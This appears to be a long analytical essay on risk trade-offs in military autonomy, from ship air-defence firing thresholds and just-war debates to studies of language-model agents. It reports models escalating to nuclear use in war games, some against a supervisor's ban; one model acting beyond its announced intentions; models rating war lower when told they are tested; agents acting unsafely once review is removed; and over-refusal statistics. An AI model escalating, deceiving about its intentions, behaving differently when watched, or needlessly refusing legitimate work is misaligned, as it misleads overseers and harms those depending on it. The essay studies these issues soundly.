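Changing the firing threshold of a ship's defence system shifts risk between airline passengers and the crew. The law limits this trade-off but leaves armies room to choose. *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (Luban, 2011) points out that the law never specifies how much danger soldiers must accept to spare civilians.

NATO faced this choice in the 1999 war over Kosovo. Its pilots flew high to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and none died in combat. According to the reports Luban cites, the bombing was less precise and killed more civilians than it would have from a lower altitude. An army can also send a machine in place of a soldier, so that waiting puts the machine at risk instead of the soldier's life.

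### Soldiers and the civilians near their enemy

Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, defend a doctrine for fighting terrorists that they first published in 2005. Asa Kasher is an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin is a former head of Israeli military intelligence. Their doctrine says a state should protect its own civilians first, then foreign civilians in territory under its effective control, then its soldiers, and then foreign civilians in territory it does not control. Soldiers come before this last group mainly because a soldier is also a citizen, often a conscript, and the state owes him a compelling justification for any danger it sends him into.

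In 2009, the philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied that the care soldiers owe people depends on whether those people are fighting, whatever their nationality. In their test case, as Luban retells it, Hezbollah fighters seize an Israeli kibbutz, and Israeli soldiers have to retake it without killing the residents, which means accepting some danger. Margalit and Walzer then replace the residents with American supporters of Israel, then with American protesters against it, and finally with Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought in as human shields. The hostages are equally innocent in every version, so Margalit and Walzer conclude that the soldiers owe them all the same care.

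In a June 2009 exchange in The New York Review of Books, Kasher and Yadlin objected that the kibbutz is in Israel and under its effective control, so their doctrine already protects everyone there. Margalit and Walzer answered that an army does not control a place it has to fight its way into. In their 2016 article, Kasher and Yadlin define control as the ability to impose one's will, through battle if necessary. That definition makes the ranking unstable, because a strong army could then count as controlling much of the territory it attacks.

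The two sides also disagree about what soldiers must give up. Kasher and Yadlin accept that an army should make sacrifices to spare civilians, but say these need not include putting soldiers' lives in danger. Their example is the more than 150,000 warning calls that Israel made to people in Gaza during its 2008–09 operation. Margalit and Walzer reply that some people never leave, because they are old or sick, are caring for someone who is, or have nowhere to go. They say the army therefore has to find out who is still there, which usually puts soldiers at risk. Kasher and Yadlin call that risk excessive once most people have heeded the warnings. They add that soldiers are not always safer than the civilians nearby, since the enemy aims at the soldiers and lays mines for them.

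Luban separates two meanings of "protect". One is defending people against enemy violence, which an army exists to do for its own people and normally owes only to them. The other is avoiding killing innocent people with one's own weapons, which soldiers owe to everyone, just as a driver has to be as careful abroad as at home. Margalit and Walzer gave a similar answer to the political scientist Avineri, who found it preposterous to expect an army to care equally for enemy civilians and its own. They answered that a state must defend its own civilians against any attack, but owes foreign civilians protection only when it is itself attacking. Luban's distinction is the most convincing argument in the dispute. An army can accept it and still show the loyalty that Kasher and Yadlin value, but that loyalty does not determine whom the army may put in the line of its own fire.

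None of them gives a figure for how much danger soldiers must accept, but Luban suggests using a risk transfer ratio, which divides the extra risk that a tactic puts on civilians by the risk it spares soldiers. In the First World War, a British soldier named Frank Richards had to throw grenades into French cellars where Germans might be hiding. He shouted a warning first in case civilians were inside, although any Germans could then have come out shooting. Luban supposes that one occupied cellar in ten held Germans and that Richards had an even chance of being hurt if he warned them, so shouting gave him a 5 percent risk per cellar. Without a warning, any civilians inside were certain to be hurt, so Luban puts the ratio at 20 to 1.

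Luban's calculation includes the chance that a cellar holds no Germans, but not the chance that it holds no civilians. If both are included, shouting removes a 90 percent risk to civilians and adds a 5 percent risk to Richards, a ratio of 18 to 1, so the correction makes little difference here. But if nine cellars in ten held Germans, Luban's method would still give about 2.2 to 1 in favour of shouting, while including both chances would give 10 percent against 45, or about 0.2 to 1. Richards would then take on more risk than he removed, unless the few cellars with civilians were crowded.

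A ranking of lives can also change when a weapon fires. Suppose a commander values a foreign passenger's life at half that of a crew member. The harm from wrongly firing, A, falls from 100 to 50, and the threshold falls from 0.71 to 0.56. The system would then fire at the contact that is 60 percent likely to be an attacker. Kasher and Yadlin wrote about terrorists who hide among civilians, so they need not accept this use of their ranking. But anyone who sets A has to give the passengers some weight, and someone who reads only the value of A in a settings file can't tell what that weight was.

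### Sending a machine instead

Much of the dispute disappears when a machine can take the soldier's place. If a robot had opened the cellar doors, it could have shouted the warning without endangering Richards. Kasher and Yadlin would have less reason to object, because the army would risk losing a robot instead of a soldier, and Margalit and Walzer would get the warning they think morality requires.

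The American philosopher Bradley Strawser argues that armies have a duty to use drones in place of crewed aircraft when they can. He holds that someone who orders another person to pursue a good goal must not expose that person to deadly risk unless the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that nothing safer could. If a drone can carry out a justified mission as well as a crewed aircraft, sending a pilot risks the pilot's life needlessly. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) quotes Strawser's view that drones continue a long history of "removing a warrior ever farther from his foe".

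The duty holds only if other things are equal, so it would not apply to a drone that protected its operator but killed more civilians. A drone could also be safer than a crewed aircraft for both operators and civilians. Over Kosovo, for instance, it could have flown low without risking a pilot.

Some critics think that soldiers may kill each other only because each side endangers the other, so a war in which one side risks nothing is unjust. But the same reasoning would forbid firing artillery from beyond the enemy's range. Putting the attackers in more danger also would not make the enemy's soldiers any safer.

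Strawser's argument supports taking the person out of the aircraft, but that does not require an autonomous weapon, because a pilot who controls the drone from a distant base is just as safe. An army needs a further reason to justify letting the drone choose its own targets, such as jamming or too little time for the pilot to respond.

### How long a machine can wait

Ronald Arkin argues that robots can hold fire for longer than frightened soldiers because a soldier who waits too long may die, whereas only a machine is lost if a robot is destroyed.

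The ship's numbers show how much this could matter. Keep the harm from a wrong engagement at A = 100, and let the harm from a wrong hold, B, vary with what the enemy would destroy. For a contact that is 90 percent likely to be an attacker, the expected losses are:

| What a wrong hold endangers | B | Fire only above | Loss from firing | Loss from holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cheap robot | 1 | 0.99 | 10 | 0.9 |
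| A robot that is hard to replace | 10 | 0.91 | 10 | 9 |
| People | 40 | 0.71 | 10 | 36 |

Suppose soldiers meet 100 such contacts while searching houses. If they follow the rule, they fire at all of them and wrongly shoot about ten people. Cheap robots would hold fire every time, and 90 of them might be lost, for a total loss of 90 instead of 1,000. The robots could also give enemy soldiers time to surrender.

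An enemy who discovers that the robots rarely shoot first can destroy them at little risk. As the army runs short of robots, each one becomes harder to replace, so B rises and the threshold falls. Arkin's advantage lasts only as long as the army is willing to keep losing them.

The advantage disappears when a machine guards people, as the ship's gun does, because B then stays at 40. A robot scouting ahead of a platoon is an intermediate case, because an attacker who destroys it may then attack the soldiers behind it.

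As in Strawser's argument, the gain comes from having nobody aboard. A remote operator can also wait without personal risk. An autonomous robot has an advantage over that operator only if the communications link fails or the software assesses contacts better than the operator does.

### Fair shares of risk

Arkin defends such weapons on the ground that they could reduce the total number of deaths. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, defend them on the ground that the risk can be fair to each person. They adapt an example from the philosopher James Lenman, in which each of 20 million people faces a 1 in 500,000 chance of death:

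| Policy | Resulting risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve the risk for everyone | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Shift risk to a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Remove the risk for half and halve it for the rest | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

Shifting risk to a minority saves more lives than halving it for everyone, but it makes a million people five times more likely to die so that others can be safer. Removing the risk for half the population and halving it for the rest is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer. Simpson and Müller argue that autonomous weapons can be fair in this second way, because the army's own soldiers leave the battlefield and face no risk, while civilians on the other side face less risk than they would from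 human soldiers.

Simpson and Müller require that civilians be in less danger than an all-human force would put them in, and that the risk to civilians be as low as technology allows. An army therefore may not make its soldiers safer by making foreign civilians less safe. On this point, Simpson and Müller agree with Margalit and Walzer.

Simpson and Müller's test treats the other side's civilians as one group, but a weapon's errors may fall mostly on a few of them. Suppose 1,000 civilians in a district each face a 1 percent risk of death from a human army, so that ten deaths are expected. An autonomous weapon might reduce the risk to 0.2 percent for 950 of them but raise it to 6 percent for 50 truck drivers, because the software mistakes their trucks for launchers. Expected deaths would fall to about five, but the drivers would be six times as likely to die. By Simpson and Müller's reasoning,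 the drivers could fairly object. To pass this test, an army has to know whom its weapon wrongly attacks as well as how often.

The test also assumes that the same war happens with or without autonomous weapons. Governments may go to war more readily when they expect to lose fewer soldiers. Heller, who otherwise defends autonomous weapons, considers this the most persuasive objection to them, though he points out that most modern weapons have had the same effect. If the weapons halved civilian deaths in each war but governments fought three wars instead of one, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

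### Killing and failing to prevent a killing

The losses of 100 and 40 in the ship example could be expected deaths, for example if the airliner carries 100 people and the bomber has a 40 percent chance of killing 100 sailors. Counting this way treats a passenger killed by the ship's missile and a sailor killed by the bomber as equal losses.

Many people think killing someone is worse than failing to stop a killing. If the commander gives twice the weight to deaths the ship causes, A rises to 200 and the threshold to 0.83. For a contact that is 80 percent likely to be an attacker, the expected loss from firing doubles from 20 to 40, while the loss from holding stays at 32, so the ship should now hold fire where it would otherwise have shot.

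The intuition is widespread, as surveys Luban cites from several cultures show. They cover cases in which someone can save five people by causing one death. The more physical violence the rescuer has to commit, the less people approve, even though five are always saved and one always dies. But the intuition could still be mistaken. Luban's better argument is about causation: someone who ships dangerous chemicals and has an accident should face the danger rather than leave it to bystanders, even if the accident was nobody's fault.

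On the other side, a sailor who is killed loses as much as a passenger does. People whose job is to act are also responsible when they fail to. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown is not excused because the sea caused the death, and a captain has a similar duty to the crew.

Automation further weakens the distinction between killing and letting die. An officer who freezes may have done nothing, but an engineer who programs a system to hold fire below a threshold of 0.71 has acted, and that setting can lead to the deaths of passengers as well as sailors. But the passengers would still die from the ship's own missile, while the sailors would die because an enemy pilot chose to attack. The sailors, unlike the passengers, also joined a navy, usually knowing the danger.

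These are good reasons to give A some extra weight, but not unlimited weight. If the commander counted deaths caused by the ship a hundred times as heavily, the threshold would rise to 0.996, and the ship would hold fire even against contacts that were 99 percent likely to be attackers. Across 100 such contacts, holding fire would on average spare one airliner with 100 people aboard and let attackers kill nearly 4,000 people. If the ship were guarding a city, many of those 4,000 would be civilians who had accepted no more risk than the passengers.

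### Who answers for a wrong engagement

Even when risk is distributed fairly, some people will be killed by mistake. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that if an autonomous weapon caused such deaths, nobody could fairly be held responsible for them. Simpson and Müller quote his example, in which an aircraft run by artificial intelligence deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly shown they want to surrender. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime.

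Sparrow considers three candidates for blame. The designers built a system to learn and act in ways they could not predict, so he thinks it unfair to blame them. The commander neither ordered this attack nor controlled the aircraft's choice. The machine cannot suffer, so punishing it makes no sense. He concludes that armies must not use such weapons, because a just war requires someone to answer for each killing.

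Simpson and Müller reply with the case of child soldiers. A child may understand too little to be fully responsible for a killing, but the adults who armed him and sent him to fight are responsible for it. Likewise, someone who gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home is to blame if the learner crashes. Simpson and Müller hold that the officers and politicians who deploy a nearly autonomous weapon are responsible for what it does.

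This reply works well against reckless deployment, but it is less clear whom to blame when everyone has been careful. Simpson and Müller accept that sometimes nobody is to blame. If engineers build a bridge to a sound standard and a once-in-300-years flood destroys it, the deaths are nobody's fault. Suppose morality allows a weapon to attack at most one civilian for every 100 combatants, and the weapon meets that standard. If its makers and users have also done their jobs properly, nobody is to blame for that civilian's death. The victim's family may still be owed compensation, as a patient may be when a useful drug causes a rare but known side effect.

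Sparrow would count that death against the weapon. But human armies also cause deaths for which nobody is punished. The Pentagon cleared the captain of the Vincennes after his crew killed 290 people. If causing a death for which nobody is to blame were enough to rule out a weapon, it would also rule out crews who make honest mistakes under pressure. This comparison holds only if investigators can establish that a mistake was honest, so an autonomous weapon would need records at least as good as the data tapes from the Vincennes, and someone able to interpret them.

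An army could nominally fill Sparrow's responsibility gap by having an officer approve every decision. If the officer always follows the system's recommendation, the army has someone to punish, but the passengers and sailors are no safer.

This arrangement can even increase the danger. Blame prevents harm when it falls on people who could have changed the result, such as those who tested the software, set the threshold or decided how many seconds the officer would have to respond. If the officer takes the blame for them, they have less reason to be careful. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn that autonomous weapons create a "moral buffer" that weakens human responsibility. An officer with no real power to decide further shields the people above from responsibility.

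### Killing without a human decision

Some critics would object to autonomous weapons even if they killed fewer innocent people and a commander answered for every death. Christof Heyns, a former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, wrote that a machine "cannot do justice to the gravity of the decision" to use force. In a passage that Heller quotes, Heyns insists that a human must make each decision anew, even if the machine is more accurate. In this view, a person killed by a machine is also wronged because nobody considered whether that particular person should die.

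Heller replies that machines carry out targeting rules that people gave them and don't decide anything themselves, so whenever an autonomous weapon kills, a human has decided to kill. This only partly answers Heyns, who wants a fresh decision about each use of force, because a rule written months earlier is a decision about a category of targets. Heller's more damaging reply is that such objections rely on an outdated picture of war in which soldiers mostly kill face to face. An artillery crew shelling a trench, for example, doesn't consider each person in it either.

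A better reply is that the civilians at risk might prefer autonomous weapons. Suppose human crews would wrongly kill ten civilians in a campaign and autonomous weapons would wrongly kill five. Civilians who did not know which of them would die would have good reason to choose the weapons, since five fewer of them would be killed. Heyns's supporters could answer that saving more lives does not always justify a killing, since surgeons may not kill one healthy patient to save five others with his organs. But the surgeon makes that patient worse off for the sake of the others, whereas weapons that reduce the risk to every civilian do not sacrifice anyone in this way. The comparison is much stronger if the weapons make some civilians, such as the truck drivers, less safe.

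Heyns's objection is strongest against weapons that select individual people to kill, and weak against a gun that shoots down missiles. It also has little to do with the airliner's passengers, because an officer who mistook the airliner for a bomber and fired would have made a fresh decision about killing the bomber's crew, not about killing the passengers.

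## Language-model agents in military decisions

Unlike the ship's defence system, which compares a radar track with a threshold, a language-model agent works on text. The model receives a request and some documents and writes a reply. The software around the model shows the reply to a person or runs parts of it as commands, such as a database search or a message to another unit. The results go back to the model, which writes the next step. A staff might use such an agent to compare three routes for a brigade, and an air-defence crew might use one to look up how a type of missile usually approaches.

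A classifier can give an uncertain aircraft identification a score of 0.6, and engineers can test whether such scores are accurate. When a planning agent is wrong about a bridge, its paragraph reads just like a correct one. The officer has no score to compare with a threshold, so automation bias is more likely to affect the decision.

Autonomous weapons and language-model agents also respond differently to requests that look dangerous. A weapon follows the fallback its designers programmed. Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests or ask for clarification, and a military agent built on such a model keeps that training unless someone changes it. In an office, refusing by default carries almost no risk.

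### War games between models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) let eight copies of one model run eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, every copy chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike, and another model summarised the consequences. The researchers ran the game ten times with each of five models in each of three opening situations. They scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear attack.

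Every model escalated at the start, and none de-escalated to a statistically significant degree over the two weeks. In the neutral scenario, which began without any attacks, GPT-3.5's average daily escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs, the score rose by more than half in a single day, and Rivera and colleagues found no reliable way to predict when this would happen.

Models with safety training rarely launched nuclear strikes. In the neutral opening, nuclear strikes made up about 0.2 percent of actions for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and GPT-4 and Claude 2 never launched one. GPT-4-Base, a version without safety training, chose them 7 percent of the time and once gave the reason "We have it! Let's use it." GPT-4-Base also lacked training in following instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

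These models are long out of date. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 study of 12 later models that found similar results, including nuclear strikes that a supervisor had forbidden.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, set three newer models against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at once. Over 21 games, the models reached these levels:

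| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% of games | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 picked a lower nuclear option, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. Payne writes in some footnotes that GPT-5.2 chose all-out war, but the main text gives the lower options it picked.

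The models sometimes reduced their use of violence. After one side took a nuclear-level action, the other de-escalated 25 percent of the time. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a minimal one to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them in about 650 moves. The mildest option any model chose was a return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of moves.

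Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play most. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so other details of those scenarios may explain part of the change. The result is still concerning for air defence, where decisions always have a deadline.

The rules of the game explain some of the escalation. Each turn, the side that had escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. A side that made a concession therefore lost territory unless its opponent conceded more. The lack of concessions under these rules is weak evidence of what the same models would advise in a crisis that a concession could end.

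Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked models for a single recommendation instead of having them play a game. Experts at CSIS wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the researchers varied the country being advised and the wording. Eight models answered each of the resulting 9,514 prompts five times. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent (ERNIE) to 23 percent (GLM), and almost all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of nuclear use, at 1.9 percent, and also the highest rate of choosing no escalation, at 58 percent.

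Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, or 31 moves by the two sides together. If each move had carried an independent 1.9 percent chance of nuclear use, about 45 percent of games would have involved nuclear use, but 95 percent did. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and scenarios, but it suggests that the rules and the interaction between the two sides increased escalation considerably.

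### What a simulated crisis can show

None of these experiments can show how often a deployed system would recommend a strike. A real staff would give the model different instructions and live intelligence, and people would read its advice before anyone acted on it. Most of the scenarios also have no agreed correct answer. Threatening nuclear force might be sound advice for one state and terrible for another, and Jensen and colleagues say they can't determine which with their design.

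The experiments are much better evidence that the advice is unstable. Jensen and colleagues repeated each prompt, changing only the order of the options, and all five answers agreed for 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Language may matter too. According to Jensen and colleagues' summary, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English.

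A language model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next, but an officer who asks once sees only one answer. If a model recommends a strike in three runs out of five, the officer has a 60 percent chance of reading a confident case for the strike and a 40 percent chance of reading a confident case against it. Asking several times would expose the disagreement, although five matching answers could still all be wrong.

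Telling a model that it is being tested also changes its answers. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. Each model rated 32 scenarios that varied five factors, such as the chance of success and the number of civilian victims. Half the prompts began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". The average rating was 20.7 without that sentence and 7.3 with it, and every model's average rating fell.

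The sentence also changed which factor had the largest effect on the ratings, from the chance of success in 17 of the 20 models without it to civilian victims in 12 of the 20 with it. This was mainly because the chance of success and public support had less effect. Chupilkin found no clear overall increase in the effect of civilian victims.

This does not prove the models were hiding anything, because the sentence hints at the kind of answer the tester wants, and a model trained to follow hints may simply follow it. The reason hardly matters to a military buyer, since telling a model that it is being tested can make it look more restrained than it will be in use.

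Good behaviour in routine exercises may mislead a buyer. In Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time at low levels of escalation but 27 percent of the time at middle levels, where 70 percent of its actions went further than it had announced.

### Tests in which refusing is safe

War games measure which action a model picks from a menu. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) tested in *AURA-Eval* whether agents notice that an ordinary request has become dangerous. They took 157 records of agents using software tools, cut each one off just before a risky step, and had a model write the next thought and action. They also edited the records to change one source of risk at a time. In one record, a user asks the agent to shut down a computer at midnight. The computer is running a video editor in the original version and an intensive-care monitor in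 the edited one.

Some of the resulting 1,249 test items come in pairs that differ in whether the agent can safely do what the user wants. A safe path exists if at least one action both carries out the request and avoids the risk described in the scenario. If no action does both, the agent should warn the user, ask a question, propose something else or refuse.

| Models | Unsafe actions when a safe path exists | Unsafe actions when none exists |
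|---|---|---|
| Frontier models, the most capable group | 5.4–7.4% | 26.8–40.0% |
| Other general open-weight models | 12.0–21.5% | 57.9–82.6% |

All 20 models acted unsafely more often when there was no safe way to reach the user's goal. They were good at taking safe routes but much worse at stopping when there were none. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. In a check on 84 actions, a larger panel of five agreed with human reviewers 79 percent of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between the two situations is far too wide for judging errors to explain.

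Removing oversight had a particularly strong effect. Of 86 cases in which an agent had acted safely, 45 became unsafe once nobody could review the action before it took effect. In one scenario, models at first did not send customers' personal data outside the company, but they sent it when the user approved the transfer in advance and then became unavailable. Jamming similarly leaves a military agent with an old approval and nobody to ask. None of the tests was military, so the effect may not be the same size in military use.

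Shang and colleagues counted every refusal as safe and treated needless refusal as a fault of usefulness. This scoring works because the danger in each scenario comes from carrying out the request. If the agent refuses to shut down the computer, for example, the patient's monitor stays on and the only cost is a slightly higher electricity bill.

A scenario with the unidentified aircraft would not fit either half of the pairs. If the risk to avoid includes both shooting down an airliner and letting a bomber through, S is empty, and refusing to advise the crew doesn't avoid the risk either. The benchmark's definition of an unsafe action includes failing to prevent the danger, so researchers could extend the benchmark to such cases, but they would then have to score a refusal by what happens next.

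### When someone depends on the answer

Suppose an evacuation planner asks an agent which roads enemy artillery can reach. If the agent refuses because the question mentions artillery, the convoy still has to leave, and the planner has to guess which route is safe. If an air-defence crew spends eight seconds on a question and gets a refusal, the aircraft has come two kilometres closer in that time.

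Suppose a medic working alone would choose the wrong treatment for 30 casualties in 100, and that the medic follows the agent's advice whenever there is any. If the agent is wrong 10 times in 100 and always answers, 10 casualties get the wrong treatment. If it refuses 40 percent of the questions at random, the number is

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 18

The refusals therefore add eight errors, which the agent's own record would not show. If the agent is wrong 45 times in 100, the medic does better with an agent that always refuses. In this example, a refusal helps only when the agent is more likely to be wrong than the person asking.

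If a language model refuses to answer a medic's question, the medic at least knows to look elsewhere, whereas a wrong answer comes with no such warning. An evasive answer can be worse than a plain refusal because the medic has to read it before finding out that it doesn't help.

### How often models refuse

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans. Refusal rates ranged from 26 percent for DeepSeek R1 to 98 percent for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. GPT-5.2 refused 95 percent of the questions and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 45 percent. The researchers counted evasive answers separately, and these reached 21 percent for MiniMax M2.

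The veterans wrote questions they considered realistic and common but also likely to trigger a refusal, so the rates don't apply to military questions in general. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which builds military models and gains if buyers distrust the public ones. Their main measure records whether a model answered, not whether the answer was right.

By contrast, *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that models rarely refused. The researchers gave 21 models, many of them older, 519 multiple-choice questions on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics, and no model refused more than 1.7 percent of them. The researchers had removed violent wording to avoid triggering safety filters, so their test was as likely to understate refusals as the veterans' questions were to overstate them. Some models still refused questions about when a crew may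 fire, apparently because of words such as "engage".

Jensen and colleagues' nuclear scenarios make the contrast sharper:

| Study | What the models had to do | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| FitzGerald and colleagues | Answer veterans' questions, chosen as likely to be refused | 26–98% |
| Johns and colleagues | Pick the correct military rule | 0–1.7% |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend a policy, with nuclear use among the escalation options | Under 0.5%, including failed answers |

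GPT-5.2 refused 95 percent of the questions in the veterans' test but gave a valid answer to more than 99 percent of the prompts in the nuclear one. Much of this difference probably comes from the format. The nuclear prompts asked for a letter from a list, which reveals nothing a criminal could use, whereas an open question about explosives or terrorist tactics may call for details that would help one. Developers train models to refuse mainly because they can't tell who is asking. That training protects the public from dangerous users, which is different from protecting a commander from bad advice.

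### A brake or a failure

The argument for keeping refusals is that the models are unreliable. Their advice on nuclear escalation can change from one run to the next, and GPT-4-Base shows how a model may act without safety training. In Johns and colleagues' test, even the best models got about one question in 20 wrong. The models were better at picking out facts, such as signs of hostile intent, than at weighing civilian harm when the facts were uncertain. Some also invented rules to justify their choices. Johns and colleagues conclude that it is premature to use general-purpose models for military decision support without further controls. On this view, a refusal is useful because it forces a person to think through the decisions that models handle worst.

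FitzGerald and colleagues argue that a military model must never refuse a legitimate question, and want closed military models to reach zero refusals. A soldier who needs to recognise bombs has to ask how people build and hide them. A refusal protects the developer from blame for a harmful answer but leaves the soldier exposed to the danger of not knowing. Johns and colleagues agree that refusal is a failure in such cases, since the operator has to carry on without help, but they would keep some refusals and train models to tell lawful requests from prohibited ones.

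The models hardly ever refused in the nuclear scenarios, where a bad recommendation could do the most harm, which is a reason not to rely on refusal to limit the use of force. Keeping the agent away from the weapons, as Kott and colleagues suggest for learning software, is more dependable. A planning agent would also need to have no command for sending orders, and even then an officer could follow its bad advice. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is partly about how far a developer may insist on such limits.

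The argument against refusing is stronger for requests that only seek information, especially on a closed network where the army already knows who is asking. But limiting an agent's commands cannot stop a fluent but wrong answer from reaching a medic. Johns and colleagues suggest a separate program that checks each answer against military rules, flags uncertainty and passes doubtful cases to a person. That would help staff planning next week's convoy more than a crew that has 80 seconds and may have nobody else to ask.

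The evidence that refusals harm soldiers is still indirect. All three studies counted refusals on written questions, and none followed a unit that had to manage without an answer. The harm probably depends heavily on whether the refusal is expected. A medic who knows that the agent won't discuss nerve agents can carry a printed card, but may have left it behind if the agent answered 60 such questions in training and then refuses one beside a casualty. Units could find many of these refusals before deployment by asking the agent their own questions several times each, because an agent that answers a question once may refuse it the next time.

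## Who may accept the risk that remains

Tests before deployment find some of an agent's faults but never all of them, so someone has to decide whether to use the agent anyway. Engineers call a decision to use it "accepting the residual risk." In the armed forces, only named officials may accept this risk, and more serious risks require a more senior official.

### Grading a hazard

The American standard is MIL-STD-882E, which the Pentagon issued in 2012. Engineers list the ways a system could accidentally kill, injure or cause damage, and grade each one for severity and probability. A hazard that could kill someone gets the top severity grade, "catastrophic". Probability covers the whole life of one item, such as a single gun. With the standard's usual figures, a catastrophic hazard goes to these officials:

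| Chance over the item's life | Risk level | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 or more | High | The service's acquisition chief |
| Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Serious | The executive over a group of programmes |
| Less than 1 in a million | Medium | The programme's manager |

Someone representing the units that will use the system also has to agree to high and serious risks.

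Engineers must reduce the risk before asking anyone to sign for it, and the standard ranks their methods. The first is to remove the hazard by design, followed by design changes that make it less likely or less severe, built-in safety devices, warnings, and finally procedures and training. Having an officer watch for a defence system's mistakes falls in that last group, although debates about autonomous weapons often treat it as the main safeguard.

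The standard deals with accidents, which makes it a poor fit for a weapon that protects people. If the ship's defence system shoots down an airliner, that is an accident. If it holds fire and a bomber sinks the ship, the sailors' deaths are not an accident, because the enemy killed them on purpose, and engineers would normally record the system's failure as poor performance. The official who signs for the system's safety may therefore see the risk of firing wrongly on the form but not the risk of wrongly holding fire. Raising the firing threshold would then look like a way to improve safety without adding any risk.

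The British test is whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable". It goes back to a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of a mine roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave a risk in place only if removing it would take money, time or trouble grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Because of the word "grossly", an employer may have to spend more on safety than the benefit seems to be worth.

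The test works well when the sacrifice is money, but it can fail when the sacrifice is lives. Suppose an extra approval on the ship would save one passenger on average but lose two sailors through delay. If an official treated the sailors' deaths as the sacrifice and set the threshold for gross disproportion at three to one, the test would require the approval even though it would kill one more person than it saved. The official has to count both groups as people at risk before asking what is practicable.

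### What clean trials can prove

To use the American table, someone has to know the probability of the hazard, and testers can only put a limit on it. Suppose a weapon wrongly fires on a share p of the civilian aircraft it meets. The chance that it makes no such error in n independent trials is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

A weapon with an error rate p above 3/n has less than a 5 percent chance of completing n trials without an error, since e^(−3) is about 0.05. Testers who see n clean trials can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that p is below about 3/n. It takes 300 clean trials to show an error rate below 1 percent and 30,000 to show one below 1 in 10,000. If the weapon makes a single error, the 30,000 rises to about 47,000. At 50 trials a day, 30,000 trials take 600 days, and testing has to start over with each new version of the software unless engineers can show that the changes don't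 matter.

Only two of the 150 radio challenges in the month before the Vincennes incident were to airliners, and two error-free trials rule out only error rates above 78 percent. If each of the 150 challenges counted as an error-free trial, together they would rule out error rates above 2 percent.

A clean record with airliners also doesn't show how often the system wrongly holds fire, because a system that couldn't fire at all would spare all 30,000 too. To measure that, testers need a second series of trials with attackers.

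The trials also have to be independent. Ten thousand simulated approaches that differ only in wind speed may provide no more evidence than a handful of independent trials, because a weapon that misreads one will probably misread most of the others.

The hardest assumption to defend is that the trials resemble the war. Suppose a weapon always misidentifies one unusual radar pattern, which turns up once in 100,000 trials. The weapon has a 74 percent chance of getting through 30,000 trials without meeting the pattern. An enemy who discovers the pattern can produce it in every tenth contact, and the weapon will then be wrong at least 10 percent of the time, a thousand times the rate the testers thought they had ruled out. Hiring people to attack the weapon during testing helps find such faults. If they find none, any remaining faults are probably hard to find, but nobody can calculate an error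 rate from that.

MIL-STD-882E states that past records can't give a failure probability for software as they can for a valve, so it grades software by how much control the software has. Software that runs dangerous hardware with nobody able to step in gets the highest grade, and its developers must analyse the requirements, design and code as well as test the result. Analysing the code helps much less with a neural network, because its behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers.

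### Who signs for an autonomous weapon

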